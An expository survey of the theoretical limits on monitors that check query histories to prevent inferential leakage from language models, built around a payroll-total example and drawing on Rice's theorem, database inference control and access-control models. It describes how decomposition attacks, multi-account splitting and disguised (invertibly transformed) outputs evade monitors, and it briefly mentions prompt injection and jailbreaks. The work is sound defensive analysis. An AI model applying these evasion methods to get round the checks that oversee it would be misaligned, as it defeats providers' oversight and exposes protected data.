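# Theoretical limits on preventing inferential leakage by monitoring query histories

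## What a monitor of query histories is asked to decide

Inferential leakage is the disclosure of a fact through answers that do not state it. Database researchers were writing about it in the 1970s. The problem has returned with large language models because a user can split a question that a model would refuse into several that it will answer, then combine the answers. This is usually called decomposition. Providers try to prevent it with monitors, which are software that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. A monitor is stateful if its decision on a request depends on the query history, meaning the earlier queries and answers that it can attribute to the same conversation, account or linked group of accounts. The theoretical literature concerns what such a monitor could guarantee if its builders made no mistakes.

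A company's payroll assistant gives out departmental totals but never an individual's pay. A user asks for the total pay of a department of ten and gets 612,000, then asks for the same total without Ana and gets 548,000. Subtracting the two shows that Ana earns 64,000. Neither answer is objectionable alone. The finance office needs the full total for its budget, and a manager planning for Ana's transfer has good reason to want the total without her. A rule against totals over small groups would not have helped, since these totals cover ten people and nine.

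In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) worked through a larger case of the same kind, in which nine people have given money to political parties and the database returns only sums over contributors who share an attribute, such as industry or region. There are twelve such sums, each over three people, and together they determine how much each person gave. They concluded that the decision to answer has to depend on the "query history" as well as on the query. They defined UNKNOWN as the set of data the user must not learn and KNOWN as the set of data the user has, and security fails once the two share an element. KNOWN can include facts from outside the database. A user who has read the figure 548,000 in an old budget can work out Ana's salary with one query, and the query history then contains only that query, which looks harmless by itself.

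### What the monitor can read

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view (the part of the record it reads), its cadence (when it makes assessments) and the function that turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The view limits how well a monitor can perform, because no scoring function can use an entry that the view leaves out.

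A stateless filter has the narrowest view. It checks one query or one answer at a time, so it passes both 612,000 and 548,000. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can subtract one from the other, provided that the user asked for both in that conversation. If he asks for the second in a new conversation the next morning, the monitor has to read across the account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a stateful defence: the provider keeps a buffer of past queries and responses under a stable account, and blocks the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The widest view covers several accounts that the provider has some reason to link, such as timing or network routing.

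Providers work at more than one of these levels. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists queries, responses, conversation history and past user interactions among the data that detection systems can analyse. It also concedes that one common design, a language model instructed to label text as harmful or harmless, is vulnerable to users who split a request into innocuous steps or spread it across accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a note on the safeguards for the company's Astra model, reports work on "cross conversation context" and a wider monitoring context for users the company rates as high risk.

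Accounts do not always correspond to individual people. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three rival laboratories ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's language model, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, therefore distinguish a linkable group, which is the set of requests that the service can tie together, from an access coalition, which is whoever pools the answers. The two can differ because one person may hold several accounts, or one office account may serve a dozen people who never share their answers. Suppose one account requests the department's salary total and another requests the total without Ana. The record looks the same whether one colleague holds both accounts or two managers who never speak hold one each, but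 only the colleague learns Ana's salary.

### Why a set of permissible strings falls short

The formal discussion starts from a definition of censorship, a word that in this literature covers any method by which a provider regulates what goes into a model or comes out of it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, take an alphabet of tokens Σ (the units of text that a language model handles) and the set Σ* of all strings that one can build from it. The provider picks out a subset P of permissible strings. A censorship mechanism is then a function f:

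f(x) = x if x ∈ P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise, where x′ ∈ P.

The substitute x′ might be "I am unable to answer". The constraints that define P can be semantic, which depend on what a text means or enables, or syntactic, which depend on its form, such as whether it matches an entry on an approved list.

For the payroll assistant, let a be the answer that gives 612,000 and b the answer that gives 548,000. If P contains both, the user can get both and subtract them to find Ana's salary. If P leaves out a, nobody can ever get the department's total. If P leaves out b, the manager planning for Ana's transfer cannot get that figure. The provider would like to release either answer to a given person but not both. No choice of P can express that rule, because whether a string is in P does not depend on what the user has already received.

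Pramod and colleagues write the general condition in the notation of logical entailment. A user has split a harmful intent h over the queries q₁, …, qₖ when the queries together suffice for h and no single one does:

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The harm belongs to the collection, so a test on its members one at a time will miss it.

One repair is to let P range over whole histories, so that {a} and {b} are each permissible but {a, b} is not. This works in theory, and a stateful monitor attempts it, but the mechanism needs the right history, which depends on what it can read and who controls each account. The provider also has far more to classify, since twenty approved answers make 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible sets. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) returned to the definition in *Position* and acknowledged that they had not considered "global" methods, which weigh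 several inputs and outputs together. They expected such methods to remain undecidable and vulnerable to decomposition, but the paper's theorems concern single strings.

### Forcing an answer and inferring one

A monitor's task also depends on what counts as success for the user. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each input q has a set T_q of impermissible outputs, and both sides can check whether an answer belongs to it. The adversary scores 1 if the answer is in T_q and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure if no input scores 1. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, are attacks of this kind. An inferential adversary wants information, and his score depends on how far the answers together have moved his beliefs towards a forbidden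 conclusion, regardless of whether any single answer broke a rule.

Suppose that no trick can make the payroll assistant print Ana's salary. The assistant is then secure against direct disclosure, but the user can still calculate her salary from two totals.

Measuring how much a user has learned requires comparing his beliefs before and after his queries. Suppose he knows that Ana's salary is 52,000, 58,000, 64,000 or 70,000, and has no reason to favour any of these. His prior, the probability he gives each option before he asks anything, is 1/4. The total of 612,000 for ten people, including Ana, hardly changes that, but it lets him calculate the average, 61,200. If he then learns that Ana earns more than the average, he can rule out 52,000 and 58,000. His posterior, the probability he gives each option after the answers, is now 1/2 for 64,000 and 1/2 for 70,000. If he also learns the total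 without Ana, he can subtract it from 612,000 to get her salary, and his posterior for 64,000 rises to 1.

Glukhov and colleagues ran experiments of this form with multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. They recorded the probability that the questioning model assigned to the correct option before and after it consulted a larger model. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, counts only belief in forbidden answers, so a user who has convinced himself that the answer is 70,000 has obtained nothing that the provider meant to protect.

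The posterior of 1/2 is a hard case for a monitor that can only allow or block. The user does not know Ana's salary, but he is now twice as likely to guess it, and someone has to decide whether that is too much. The leak also depends on the user's prior, which the provider does not observe. The same answers leak nothing to a colleague who already knew what Ana earns. Glukhov and colleagues deal with this by requiring a defence to hold for the worst case in a collection of priors, which is safe but probably strict for most users.

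### Four senses of "limit"

Writers on this subject often say that a monitor "cannot" prevent leakage, and they mean at least four different things by it.

A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Glukhov and colleagues claim that semantic censorship is undecidable, using Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the behaviour of computer programs. Faster hardware would not help, but the claim is about the worst case, so a monitor might still be right about every request that anyone actually sends. The salary question is decidable, because a monitor can answer it by subtraction.

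Other questions can be decided by an algorithm, but running it would take too much computation to be practical. A hundred approved answers, instead of twenty, can form more than 10³⁰ possible sets. Glukhov and colleagues consider a model so restricted that it works as a large lookup table. They grant that its provider could in principle verify every bounded combination of inputs and outputs, but add that this could take an unreasonable amount of computation. Plain sums have shortcuts that avoid the enumeration, so how much this limit matters depends on the kind of question users are allowed to ask.

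A monitor may run quickly and correctly and still not usefully limit how much a user learns. Suppose that the assistant does answer questions about Ana's pay, but with a random error of typically 5,000. One reply reveals little, but the average of a hundred replies with independent errors is typically off by only 500, and further replies narrow it more. A user can't learn more than the full answer to a four-option question, so "unbounded" leakage here means that nothing stops the user from learning that answer. Limiting the leakage from each reply doesn't limit the total, which is why the guarantee in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* covers a stated number of queries.

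Some protections work but block too many legitimate questions. An assistant that refuses every question about pay tells nobody what Ana earns and is trivial to build, but the finance office can't use it to get pay totals. Pramod and colleagues account for this in their scoring, which counts the attacks a monitor catches while flagging fewer than one harmless transcript in ten.

These limits require different kinds of evidence. A proof of undecidability does not measure how much information leaks in an ordinary month, and a monitor's good benchmark results do not refute the proof. Glukhov and colleagues argue for three of the limits in one paper: semantic censorship is undecidable, checking all combinations takes too much computation, and real guarantees would severely restrict the model's usefulness. All three claims may be true, but an objection to one does not refute the others.

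### Who holds what

The debate has four main views, three of which come from papers with the same first author, David Glukhov of the University of Toronto. *LLM Censorship* and *Position* both argue that no monitor can decide in general which texts, or combinations of texts, are harmful. They also argue that censorship is a computer security problem, which providers should address with tools such as access controls instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* treats leakage as a quantity that a provider can measure and keep within a budget. The fourth view is that trained monitors are good enough. Brown and colleagues, who call stateful defences promising, and Pramod and colleagues, whose best monitors separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, come closest to this view, though neither group offers a guarantee.

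## The view that no monitor can decide which answers combine into harm

Glukhov and colleagues made this case in *LLM Censorship* and revised it a year later in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue from the theory of computation that no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless. They also argue that a model can disguise its output so that a monitor learns nothing from it, and that users can assemble forbidden material from permitted parts. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so each has to be assessed separately.

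### Programs and Rice's theorem

Language models write code, and a provider may want to block a program because of what it would do when run. Glukhov and colleagues begin with programs because a program's "behaviour" has an exact meaning. They represent a program as a Turing machine M, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. Its language, L(M), is the set of inputs it accepts. A program that accepts 64,000 and rejects everything else would disclose Ana's salary to anyone who tried the numbers in turn. Suppose the company forbids programs that behave this way and permits all others.

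Let Π be the set of languages that such a rule permits. Rice's theorem states that if Π is nontrivial, meaning that it contains the languages of some programs but not those of others, then no algorithm can determine, for every program M, whether L(M) ∈ Π.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If such an algorithm existed, called Halt, someone could use it to write a program called Paradox. Paradox takes the text of a program P and uses Halt to determine whether P stops when given its own text. It loops forever if Halt's answer is "stops", and stops otherwise. When Paradox is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong in that case.

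To get from there to Rice's theorem, take any program M and any input w. Write a new program Q that, given an input x, first runs M on w, discards the result, and then accepts x only if x is 64,000. If M stops on w, Q accepts 64,000 alone, so the company forbids it. If M runs forever, Q never gets as far as checking x and accepts nothing, so the company permits it. A monitor that classified every such Q correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The construction works for any nontrivial rule, because it needs only one program whose behaviour puts it in the opposite category from a program that accepts nothing.

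Glukhov and colleagues then extend the result from programs to text. Their set P contains every permissible string, whether prose or code. Checking whether a string is a well-formed program is easy, so an algorithm that decided membership in P could be combined with this check to identify the permissible programs. Since no algorithm can identify them, none can decide membership in P.

This argument assumes that a program's permissibility depends only on its behaviour, which Glukhov and colleagues build into their definition of semantic censorship. A ban on code that contains the figure 64,000 would be decidable, though easy to evade. Glukhov and colleagues say that their results imply undecidability only for programs, but they summarise the argument as if it covered text in general. The broader claim is correct for a model that can write code, because one undecidable family of strings makes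 the whole set undecidable. It gives no reason to think that departmental totals, or a paragraph about them, are hard to classify.

Fox (2024) also questioned how far Rice's theorem reaches. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, he looked at traits that people want AI systems to have, such as being contained or moral. Contrary to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, he found that the theorem does not in general show such traits to be undecidable. It applies only to properties of the language that a program recognises, and these traits may not be such properties.

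### An earlier proof about combining answers

Rice's theorem deals with one program at a time, but a monitor of query histories has to determine whether several individually harmless answers together lead to a forbidden conclusion. Database researchers had already asked whether an algorithm could do this, and in 1990 Bhavani Thuraisingham, then at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, proved that in general none can. She studied military databases, in which every item has a classification and users may read only up to their own level. Her *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* gives the example of names and salaries that are unclassified separately but classified together. A user can match names to salaries by retrieving names with employee numbers, and later salaries with employee numbers.

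Her lecture slides give the formal result in terms of privacy levels. In Thuraisingham (2018), *Secure Data Management*, a system has four parts: the stored data B, the rules F by which a user can derive new items, the constraints C that mark some items as protected, and an algorithm A that assigns each item its level. Write Cn_F(B) for everything that follows from B under the rules. The problem at level L is then the set

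PP[L] = {⟨B, F, C, A⟩ : Level(B) ≤ L, and some x in Cn_F(B) has Level(x) > L}.

It contains every system in which data open to users at level L lead to something above that level.

To prove that this set can be undecidable, Thuraisingham constructs a database whose items are pairs of numbers. Only the pair (0, 0) is protected. She fixes a program e and gives the user these rules:

- From (u, v), where u is not 0, check whether v encodes a complete run of program e on input u that ends with the program stopping. If it does not, derive (u, v+1). If it does, derive (0, u+v).
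- From (0, v), where v is not 0, derive (0, v−1).

Suppose the user starts with (3, 0) and the check first succeeds when v is 2. The user derives (3, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 5), then counts down through (0, 4) to (0, 0), the protected item. If program e never stops on input 3, the second number increases forever and the user never reaches (0, 0). A monitor that could always determine whether the starting item leads to the protected item could also determine whether the program stops, which for a suitable choice of e is the halting problem.

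This is closer to a history monitor's task than Rice's theorem is. The list of protected items has one entry, and anyone can check whether a given item is on it. The only difficulty is working out what the public items imply.

The theorem shows that no monitor can decide which answers combine into harm in systems whose rules are rich enough to imitate any program. Thuraisingham showed that for any set whose members a program can list, there is a database whose inference problem is equally hard. Some of those sets are trivial, so some of these databases have trivial inference problems. In a payroll system where the only possible derivations are additions and subtractions, a monitor can always finish the calculation.

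Under her result, a program that works through the derivations one by one will still eventually find a leak if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. Computer scientists call such a question semidecidable. According to the US National Computer Security Center (NCSC), Goguen and Meseguer had remarked in 1984 that for most inference systems of interest the question is semidecidable at best. A provider would like confirmation that an answer is safe before releasing it, which such a search may never give.

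According to *Data and Applications Security*, John Campbell of the US National Security Agency called the proof one of the important developments in database security. Researchers kept working on inference control afterwards by studying particular classes of inference and building tools for them. The NCSC also concluded that the problem had to be bounded, but its reason was that no system can account for a user's outside knowledge and reasoning. That would still be true if every question about inference were decidable.

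### What a cautious monitor can still do

Both proofs allow programs or derivations of unlimited length. Real models produce texts of limited length on machines with limited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" under those conditions. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so a table with the right verdict for each one counts as an algorithm. But no single procedure can fill in the table for every length, because that procedure would solve the halting problem, and at realistic lengths the table would be too large to store.

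Limiting memory similarly makes it possible in principle to decide whether a program stops. A program with a fixed amount of memory either stops or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself, so an observer who waits long enough can always tell which. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so the wait may be too long to be practical. Glukhov and colleagues make much the same point about malware. Its creators work to evade detection, and a general method of verifying its behaviour remains hard to build.

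A better reply is that a monitor doesn't have to classify everything correctly. It can permit a decidable subset A of the permissible set P and refuse the rest, so that nothing forbidden gets through. For example, it might permit a program only if it can prove within a minute that the program is harmless. It would then refuse program Q from the proof of Rice's theorem, because it would find no proof that Q is harmless. Rice's theorem allows a cautious monitor of this kind, though it rules out an exact one, for which A = P.

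Every cautious monitor refuses infinitely many harmless programs. If A left out only finitely many, engineers could add them by hand and obtain an exact monitor, which Rice's theorem rules out. But these refusals are counted over all possible programs, and the theorem doesn't determine what share of users' actual requests would be harmless programs that the monitor refuses. That share could be close to zero. There is also no best cautious monitor, because adding one more harmless program to A always gives a better one.

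Database researchers had worked out cautious tests of this kind. The NCSC describes one by Marks (1994), which checks whether records open to everyone happen to imply protected ones. If everyone who parks on level two earns more than 60,000, the test treats the parking list as a possible leak, even if the pattern is a coincidence, because somebody with outside knowledge might be able to connect the two. If the records show no such implication, no chain of reasoning can lead from one to the other, even through facts that the database doesn't contain. The test is stricter than it needs to be, but it gives a guarantee when both ends of the chain are in the database. A language model has no comparable list of everything it might disclose.

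The most cautious monitor refuses every query. Thuraisingham recalls a suggestion at a 1998 conference in Melbourne that the only way to handle inference was to give out no samples of data. She objected that this could amount to denial of service, because it would withhold safe data. A provider that accepts some unnecessary refusals needs to know how many to expect, and undecidability proofs do not provide that number.

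A provider could also assume a limit on the effort a user will put in. The NCSC report records a complaint by Denning and Morgenstern that a purely informational measure of inference ignores the computation needed to draw it. For example, one can in principle read most encrypted texts by trying every key, but this is hardly practical. A monitor might therefore check whether the user can reach a protected item in at most k steps. If each step offers finitely many conclusions, an algorithm can list them all, so the question is decidable. In Thuraisingham's database with k set at 1,000, the monitor follows the rules for 1,000 steps and then stops, deliberately letting longer chains through. Choosing k is difficult because users can also run long chains of inference on a computer.

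*Position* concedes, as the 2023 preprint does not, that undecidability implies only that unverifiable edge cases exist. Adversaries may be unable to find or exploit these cases reliably, so requiring every case to be verifiable may be "overly conservative". Glukhov and colleagues do not extend this concession to disguised outputs or to composition, both of which they think adversaries could use reliably. The later paper's practical case therefore depends on the arguments about disguised outputs and composition.

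### Disguised outputs

Limits on length are no escape from the argument about disguise, which Glukhov and colleagues state as Theorem 2.5. It concerns a monitor that reads the model's output and nothing else. Let Σⁿ be the set of all strings of at most n tokens, and let g be a transformation of these strings that has an inverse, g⁻¹. A user who knows g⁻¹ can recover the original string x from g(x), so he learns the same thing from either. The theorem builds on this through a definition: if x is impermissible, then g(x) is impermissible too, assuming that the recipient knows g⁻¹. It also assumes that the model can apply any transformation the user describes to its own answer. If the user may know an arbitrary g⁻¹ that the monitor lacks, the conclusion is that

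P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

Either nothing is permissible or everything is.

The proof can be illustrated with only four possible strings: aa, ab, ba and bb. Suppose the provider permits aa and ab and forbids ba and bb, and let g switch the first letter between a and b. If the model outputs aa, it might have produced it by applying g to ba, in which case a user who knows g can recover ba. By the definition, aa is then impermissible. So is ab, because it could be a disguised bb. No permitted strings remain, so the original division was inconsistent. The only consistent lists are the one with no strings and the one with all four, because any other list has a permitted string that can be exchanged with a forbidden one.

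The division can be uneven. If the provider forbids only bb, then for each of the other three strings there is a transformation that swaps it with bb. The user may know any of these transformations, so forbidding one string is enough to rule out the rest.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that an output could be a disguised forbidden string to the claim that a monitor must treat it as one. The definition makes aa impermissible if the user knows g⁻¹, but the proof shows only that he may know it. The proof therefore needs a further rule that a monitor must refuse any output which some user could conceivably decode into something forbidden. The theorem holds under that rule, but adopting it is a decision about how much risk to accept.

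Suppose a thousand people would receive the answer aa from the assistant, and one of them has arranged for it to stand for ba. Permitting the answer leaks ba once, while refusing it denies the other 999 people an answer they were entitled to. Most providers would permit it if ba were somebody's height and might refuse if ba were much more dangerous. The theorem determines the choice only for a provider that tolerates no leaks.

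On a more modest reading, which seems harder to dispute, the theorem shows that whether a string is permissible depends on the recipient as well as the string. Under the definition, the same string can be harmless to one recipient and forbidden to another, depending on what each knows. A single set P cannot record this difference, just as it could not record which payroll total a manager already held. On this reading, a provider that wants to judge outputs by their meaning has to take the recipient into account.

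The theorem also assumes a capable model. In the 2023 preprint, Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models often make arithmetic mistakes, so this assumption might fail unless the model had tools such as a code interpreter. A year later they judged GPT-4 impressive at transforming strings, though the stronger GPT-4-turbo still gave poorer answers when it disguised its communication. They expect the assumption to become more likely to hold as models improve, so a model's incompetence is a poor safeguard for a provider.

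The proof also requires a user who knows the list of permitted strings, because its transformation must map forbidden strings exactly onto permitted ones. Glukhov and colleagues accept that adversaries typically lack this knowledge and would have to use a general-purpose transformation. The disguised answer will then usually look like nonsense, which a cautious monitor can refuse. If the provider permits only a short list of approved templates, a disguised answer is extremely unlikely to match one.

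The theorem does not apply to syntactic rules. If a rule forbids a certain word, a disguised answer that omits the word complies, but the user may still learn what the rule's author wanted to hide.

### Permitted parts and a structure the monitor does not have

The composition argument applies to syntactic rules too. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden string w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each eᵢ is a permitted expression and S is the structure that combines them. For Ana's salary the parts are 612,000 and 548,000, and S is subtraction. Any complex expression breaks down into simpler ones and finally into letters, which a provider cannot forbid without making the model useless. The user can collect the parts in separate conversations, through separate accounts or from different public models. A monitor that judges each part by itself has neither the other parts nor S. Glukhov and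 colleagues conclude that defence is futile in most cases. They credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea: in his fiction, several robots each perform a step that looks innocent, and together the steps harm a person.

This view, unlike Theorem 2.5, is mainly an observation about what a monitor can read. It assumes that the parts arrive separately and that nobody reassembles the record. A stateful monitor weakens that assumption, because the query history contains every part the user requested under accounts the provider can link. S still doesn't appear in the history, since the user can do the subtraction on paper.

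Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge an important limit on the argument. The user must already know S and which permitted requests will produce the parts. For example, a user who wants to spell out a secret word by asking for its letters in order has to know the word first, so he learns nothing from the letters.

Ana's salary is the opposite case. Everybody knows how to subtract, so S contributes almost nothing and the two answers contribute nearly everything. Most real questions probably fall between these cases, with a user who has part of the plan and needs the rest. How much protection the limit offers therefore depends on how much of the knowledge is in the structure and how much is in the parts. The user's need for prior knowledge doesn't refute the composition argument, but it may put some forbidden conclusions beyond a beginner's reach. Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical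 risk needs to be assessed case by case.

In the preprint, Glukhov and colleagues allow that a user might also learn from the model how the parts fit together. That makes the attack available to less knowledgeable users. It also gives a stateful monitor more evidence, because a request for this structure enters the query history and is often more revealing than a request for a part. For example, a payroll user who asks how to find one person's pay from group totals reveals a good deal about his plans.

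Glukhov and colleagues ask how few outputs a provider could permit. Suppose an assistant has only two possible outputs, "noted" and "done". If which one appears depends on a protected fact, each answer can carry one bit of information, and k answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. Two answers would be enough to tell apart the four salaries that Ana might have. Any two distinct outputs have this capacity, whatever they mean. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that output censorship can guarantee secrecy only if it permits a single output. Even the refusal message counts as an output, since the definition of censorship puts it in P.

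Capacity is an upper limit, and ordinary use may fall far short of it. To approach the limit, the model would have to encode the protected fact and its outputs would have to vary with it. Glukhov and colleagues say that their worst case relies on weak controls over what users can ask. The same limit also helps the provider, since k one-bit answers cannot carry more than k bits, and proponents of leakage budgets use this bound.

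### Monitors that read inputs as well as outputs

Glukhov and colleagues did not study "global" methods, which include monitors of query histories. They expect undecidability and composition to apply to such methods, but say that the strict impossibility result for outputs would not.

They do not explain why Theorem 2.5 fails here, but the proof relies on a transformation that the monitor does not have, and the user has to describe that transformation to the model. In the world of four strings, a monitor that can read the requests would find the instruction to change the first letter. It could then turn aa back into ba, which is on the forbidden list. If the record contains no such instruction, aa is most likely the untransformed answer.

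This doesn't give the monitor a guarantee. The user may describe the transformation as a program, and Glukhov and colleagues point out that judging such instructions runs into undecidability again. A cautious monitor can refuse any transformation it can't reverse, but it will then also refuse some people who have ordinary reasons for using unusual formats. Cryptographic results also limit what a monitor can recognise if it has much less computing power than the model. Even so, the monitor is far better placed than one that reads only outputs, which can't distinguish aa from a disguised ba.

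Glukhov and colleagues add that if anyone knew how to do global censorship, which they equate with knowing how to censor inputs properly, checks on single strings could replace it. This may be true of a single exchange, but not of a query history. A check that examines one request at a time cannot keep a manager from getting both payroll totals, however well it analyzes each request.

*Modeling Computer Insecurity* (Engle, Whalen and Bishop, 2008) shows that no algorithm can reliably confirm that a machine is secure under a given policy, even with unlimited time, though one can eventually recognise an insecure machine. But whether the machine's current configuration is secure is decidable. A stateful monitor can likewise check one state at a time. Before each answer is released, it can add that answer to the history and check the result, so it doesn't have to predict where the conversation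 will go.

How much this helps depends on the policy. A monitor can enforce "Never release both totals to the same account" with a simple lookup, but someone must have noticed beforehand that the two totals are dangerous together. "Never let a user work out Ana's salary" doesn't require that foresight, but the monitor has to determine what follows from the answers. This is easy for sums. For inference rules as rich as those in Thuraisingham's proof, no algorithm can do it in every case, so the monitor must either assume a limit on the user's effort or refuse any query it cannot certify as safe.

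Composition is harder to handle by refusing when in doubt. If both totals passed through the monitor, it can try the subtraction itself and refuse the second request, but not if the user found one of the totals in an old budget. Glukhov and colleagues are right that global methods remain vulnerable in this way, but they do not estimate how vulnerable. That depends on how much of what a user needs comes through accounts that the provider can link. A monitor that reads the whole history and refuses when in doubt is compatible with all three of their arguments, as long as the provider claims to control only what its own answers add to a stated body of outside knowledge.

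## The view that output censorship is a security problem

In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues argued that providers should treat the censorship of language models as a security problem. As security engineers do, providers would first specify who the adversary is, what the adversary can do and which policy must hold, then look for a mechanism that they can show enforces the policy. Glukhov and colleagues called the usual reliance on language models to detect forbidden content "fundamentally misguided".

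### Stating the adversary and the policy

For the payroll assistant, the adversary might be an employee who has one account and works alone. He knows his own salary and who works in each department, and he can ask as many questions as he likes. The policy is that no sequence of answers lets him calculate another person's pay. One mechanism enforces this by giving each account only totals for groups of at least five people, and never two totals that include the same person. Each salary is then part of at most one total, with at least three others that the employee doesn't know, so he can't isolate it. The proof is short, and it clearly stops applying if the employee has an old budget or a colleague shares answers with him.

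The evidence for a classifier trained to recognise people who are working out salaries is its success rate on test data. That rate describes only the attempts collected for the test, whereas an adversary can choose others and keep trying. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed at least once nearly three times in five. This isn't an estimate of Astra's actual risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring. But it shows why a large improvement in the average refusal rate may give little protection against a persistent user.

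Security engineers also assume that the adversary knows how the mechanism works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Glukhov and colleagues want providers to adopt this principle in place of "security through obscurity". The payroll rule meets this standard, because an employee who reads it learns which totals he will be refused but nothing about anyone's pay. A classifier usually does worse, because an adversary with his own copy could search it for mistakes.

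Whether this matters depends on what the provider wants. Glukhov and colleagues admit that the AI safety community has not said clearly whether it wants guarantees, and that it may settle for empirical demonstrations. A provider that wants fewer incidents next year has good reason to care about average scores. Glukhov and colleagues aim their argument at cases where one failure would be very serious, such as leaking information that threatens national security.

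### Approved templates

Their first construction is a list of everything the model may output. A prompt template is a sequence

T = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), where each tᵢ ∈ Σ ∪ V.

A template combines words from the ordinary vocabulary, Σ, with variables from a set V, which are blanks that point to content stored elsewhere. For example, an assistant that summarises e-mail could have a template for reporting a meeting request, with blanks for the name, date, time and topic. A language model may choose the template that fits best, but it doesn't compose the sentence. The provider could find useful templates by grouping past requests, and reviewers could then read every template.

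Reading the templates would not protect Ana, because a template such as "The total pay of [group] is [amount]" is harmless and the leak comes entirely from the amounts. The 2024 paper adds that when an output goes to another model or tool, the provider should also restrict what can go in the blanks and have ordinary software fill them in. For payroll data, that restriction provides most of the protection.

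Even if a provider restricts outputs to templates, users who can write whatever they like to the model may be able to make its choice of template depend on a protected fact. Glukhov and colleagues therefore consider templates for inputs as well. If the model also always gives the same output for the same input, the provider can replace it with a lookup table, which has no instruction-following ability for users to exploit.

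Suppose the provider approves 50 templates with 20 permitted fillings each. A reviewer can read the 1,000 outputs in a few days, but they form 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. A computer checking a million sets a second would need about eight billion years to check all the sets of ten. The provider could limit each account to three answers, but few people would use such an assistant. The rule about overlapping totals avoids this enumeration because one proof covers every combination, but that proof relies on the answers being sums, and nobody has a comparable proof for sentences in general.

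The main objection to templates is that they remove most of what people want from a general assistant. Glukhov and colleagues accept that templates would exclude many safe strings and that the lookup table would be far less useful than existing models. The loss seems nearly total for a general assistant, because people value it for answering questions that nobody foresaw, and a list approved in advance leaves out those answers. Templates suit narrow jobs such as announcing meetings or reporting departmental totals, where a company may need a language model only to work out which template the user wants.

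### Security levels

The second construction, access control, restricts who may read or change information without requiring anyone to judge what a text means. It assigns a security level to every user, program and file, and limits the flow of information between levels. Bell and LaPadula published the classic model for confidentiality in 1973, and *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) summarises its two rules. A user may read a file only if his clearance is high enough and his work requires it. He may write to a file only if its classification is at least as high as that of everything he is drawing on. Under these rules, the editor of the staff newsletter can't open the salary file, and a payroll officer who can open it can't copy from it into the newsletter.

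Biba's 1977 model reverses the read and write rules used for confidentiality in order to protect integrity, which means keeping unreliable data out of reliable data. A program may read only from its own level or higher, and write only to its own level or lower. A payroll program therefore may not take figures from a stranger's e-mail, and an assistant at the stranger's level may not alter the salary table.

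Glukhov and colleagues adapt Biba's rules to language models. They distinguish between subjects (which give instructions), tools (which carry them out) and objects (files). Users are subjects and a code interpreter is a tool, but a model is both a subject and a tool. A model also can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker may take control of it through a sentence in an incoming e-mail, which is called prompt injection. Under the adapted rules, a tool follows instructions only from subjects at its own level or higher, and a subject can't create anything above its own level. Many models start at the lowest level and take on the level of whoever first prompts them. The rules reduce to Biba's, so they keep his guarantee that information flows only from more trusted parts of the system to less trusted ones.

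That guarantee protects integrity, whereas inferential leakage is a failure of confidentiality. Glukhov and colleagues say that their rules are easy to adapt, but their example lets subjects read only at their own level or higher, which is the integrity rule again. To protect Ana's salary, a provider needs the rules of Bell and LaPadula, which are very strict. Because the assistant computes a departmental total from ten secret salaries, the writing rule requires the total to be as secret as they are. A finance office without clearance for individual pay could not see it.

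The system therefore needs an exception for totals, and that exception lets out both 612,000 and 548,000. Glukhov and colleagues use censorship to make such exceptions, letting information pass where the levels alone would stop it, for example in an approved template. This helps because the provider needs to guard against inference only at the exceptions rather than throughout the system, but doing so there is as hard as before.

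### Access that depends on history

Fixed levels also can't express the rule that a manager may have either payroll total but not both. Financial firms have long followed a similar rule. An analyst is free at the start to choose either of two competing oil companies, but after seeing one company's confidential plans, he must not advise the other. Brewer and Nash turned this practice, known as the Chinese Wall, into a formal model.

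In their model, the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open anything. Once he has opened the files of Oil Company A, he can still open those of Bank A but not those of Oil Company B. If he had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A would be closed to him. The computer keeps a table N with a row for each user and a column for each file, and marks N(u, r) as true once user u has opened file r. Write x for a file's conflict class and y for its company. A user who has already opened some files may open file r if and only if, for every file c among them,

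x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r.

This is a stateful monitor, and its decision is a simple lookup.

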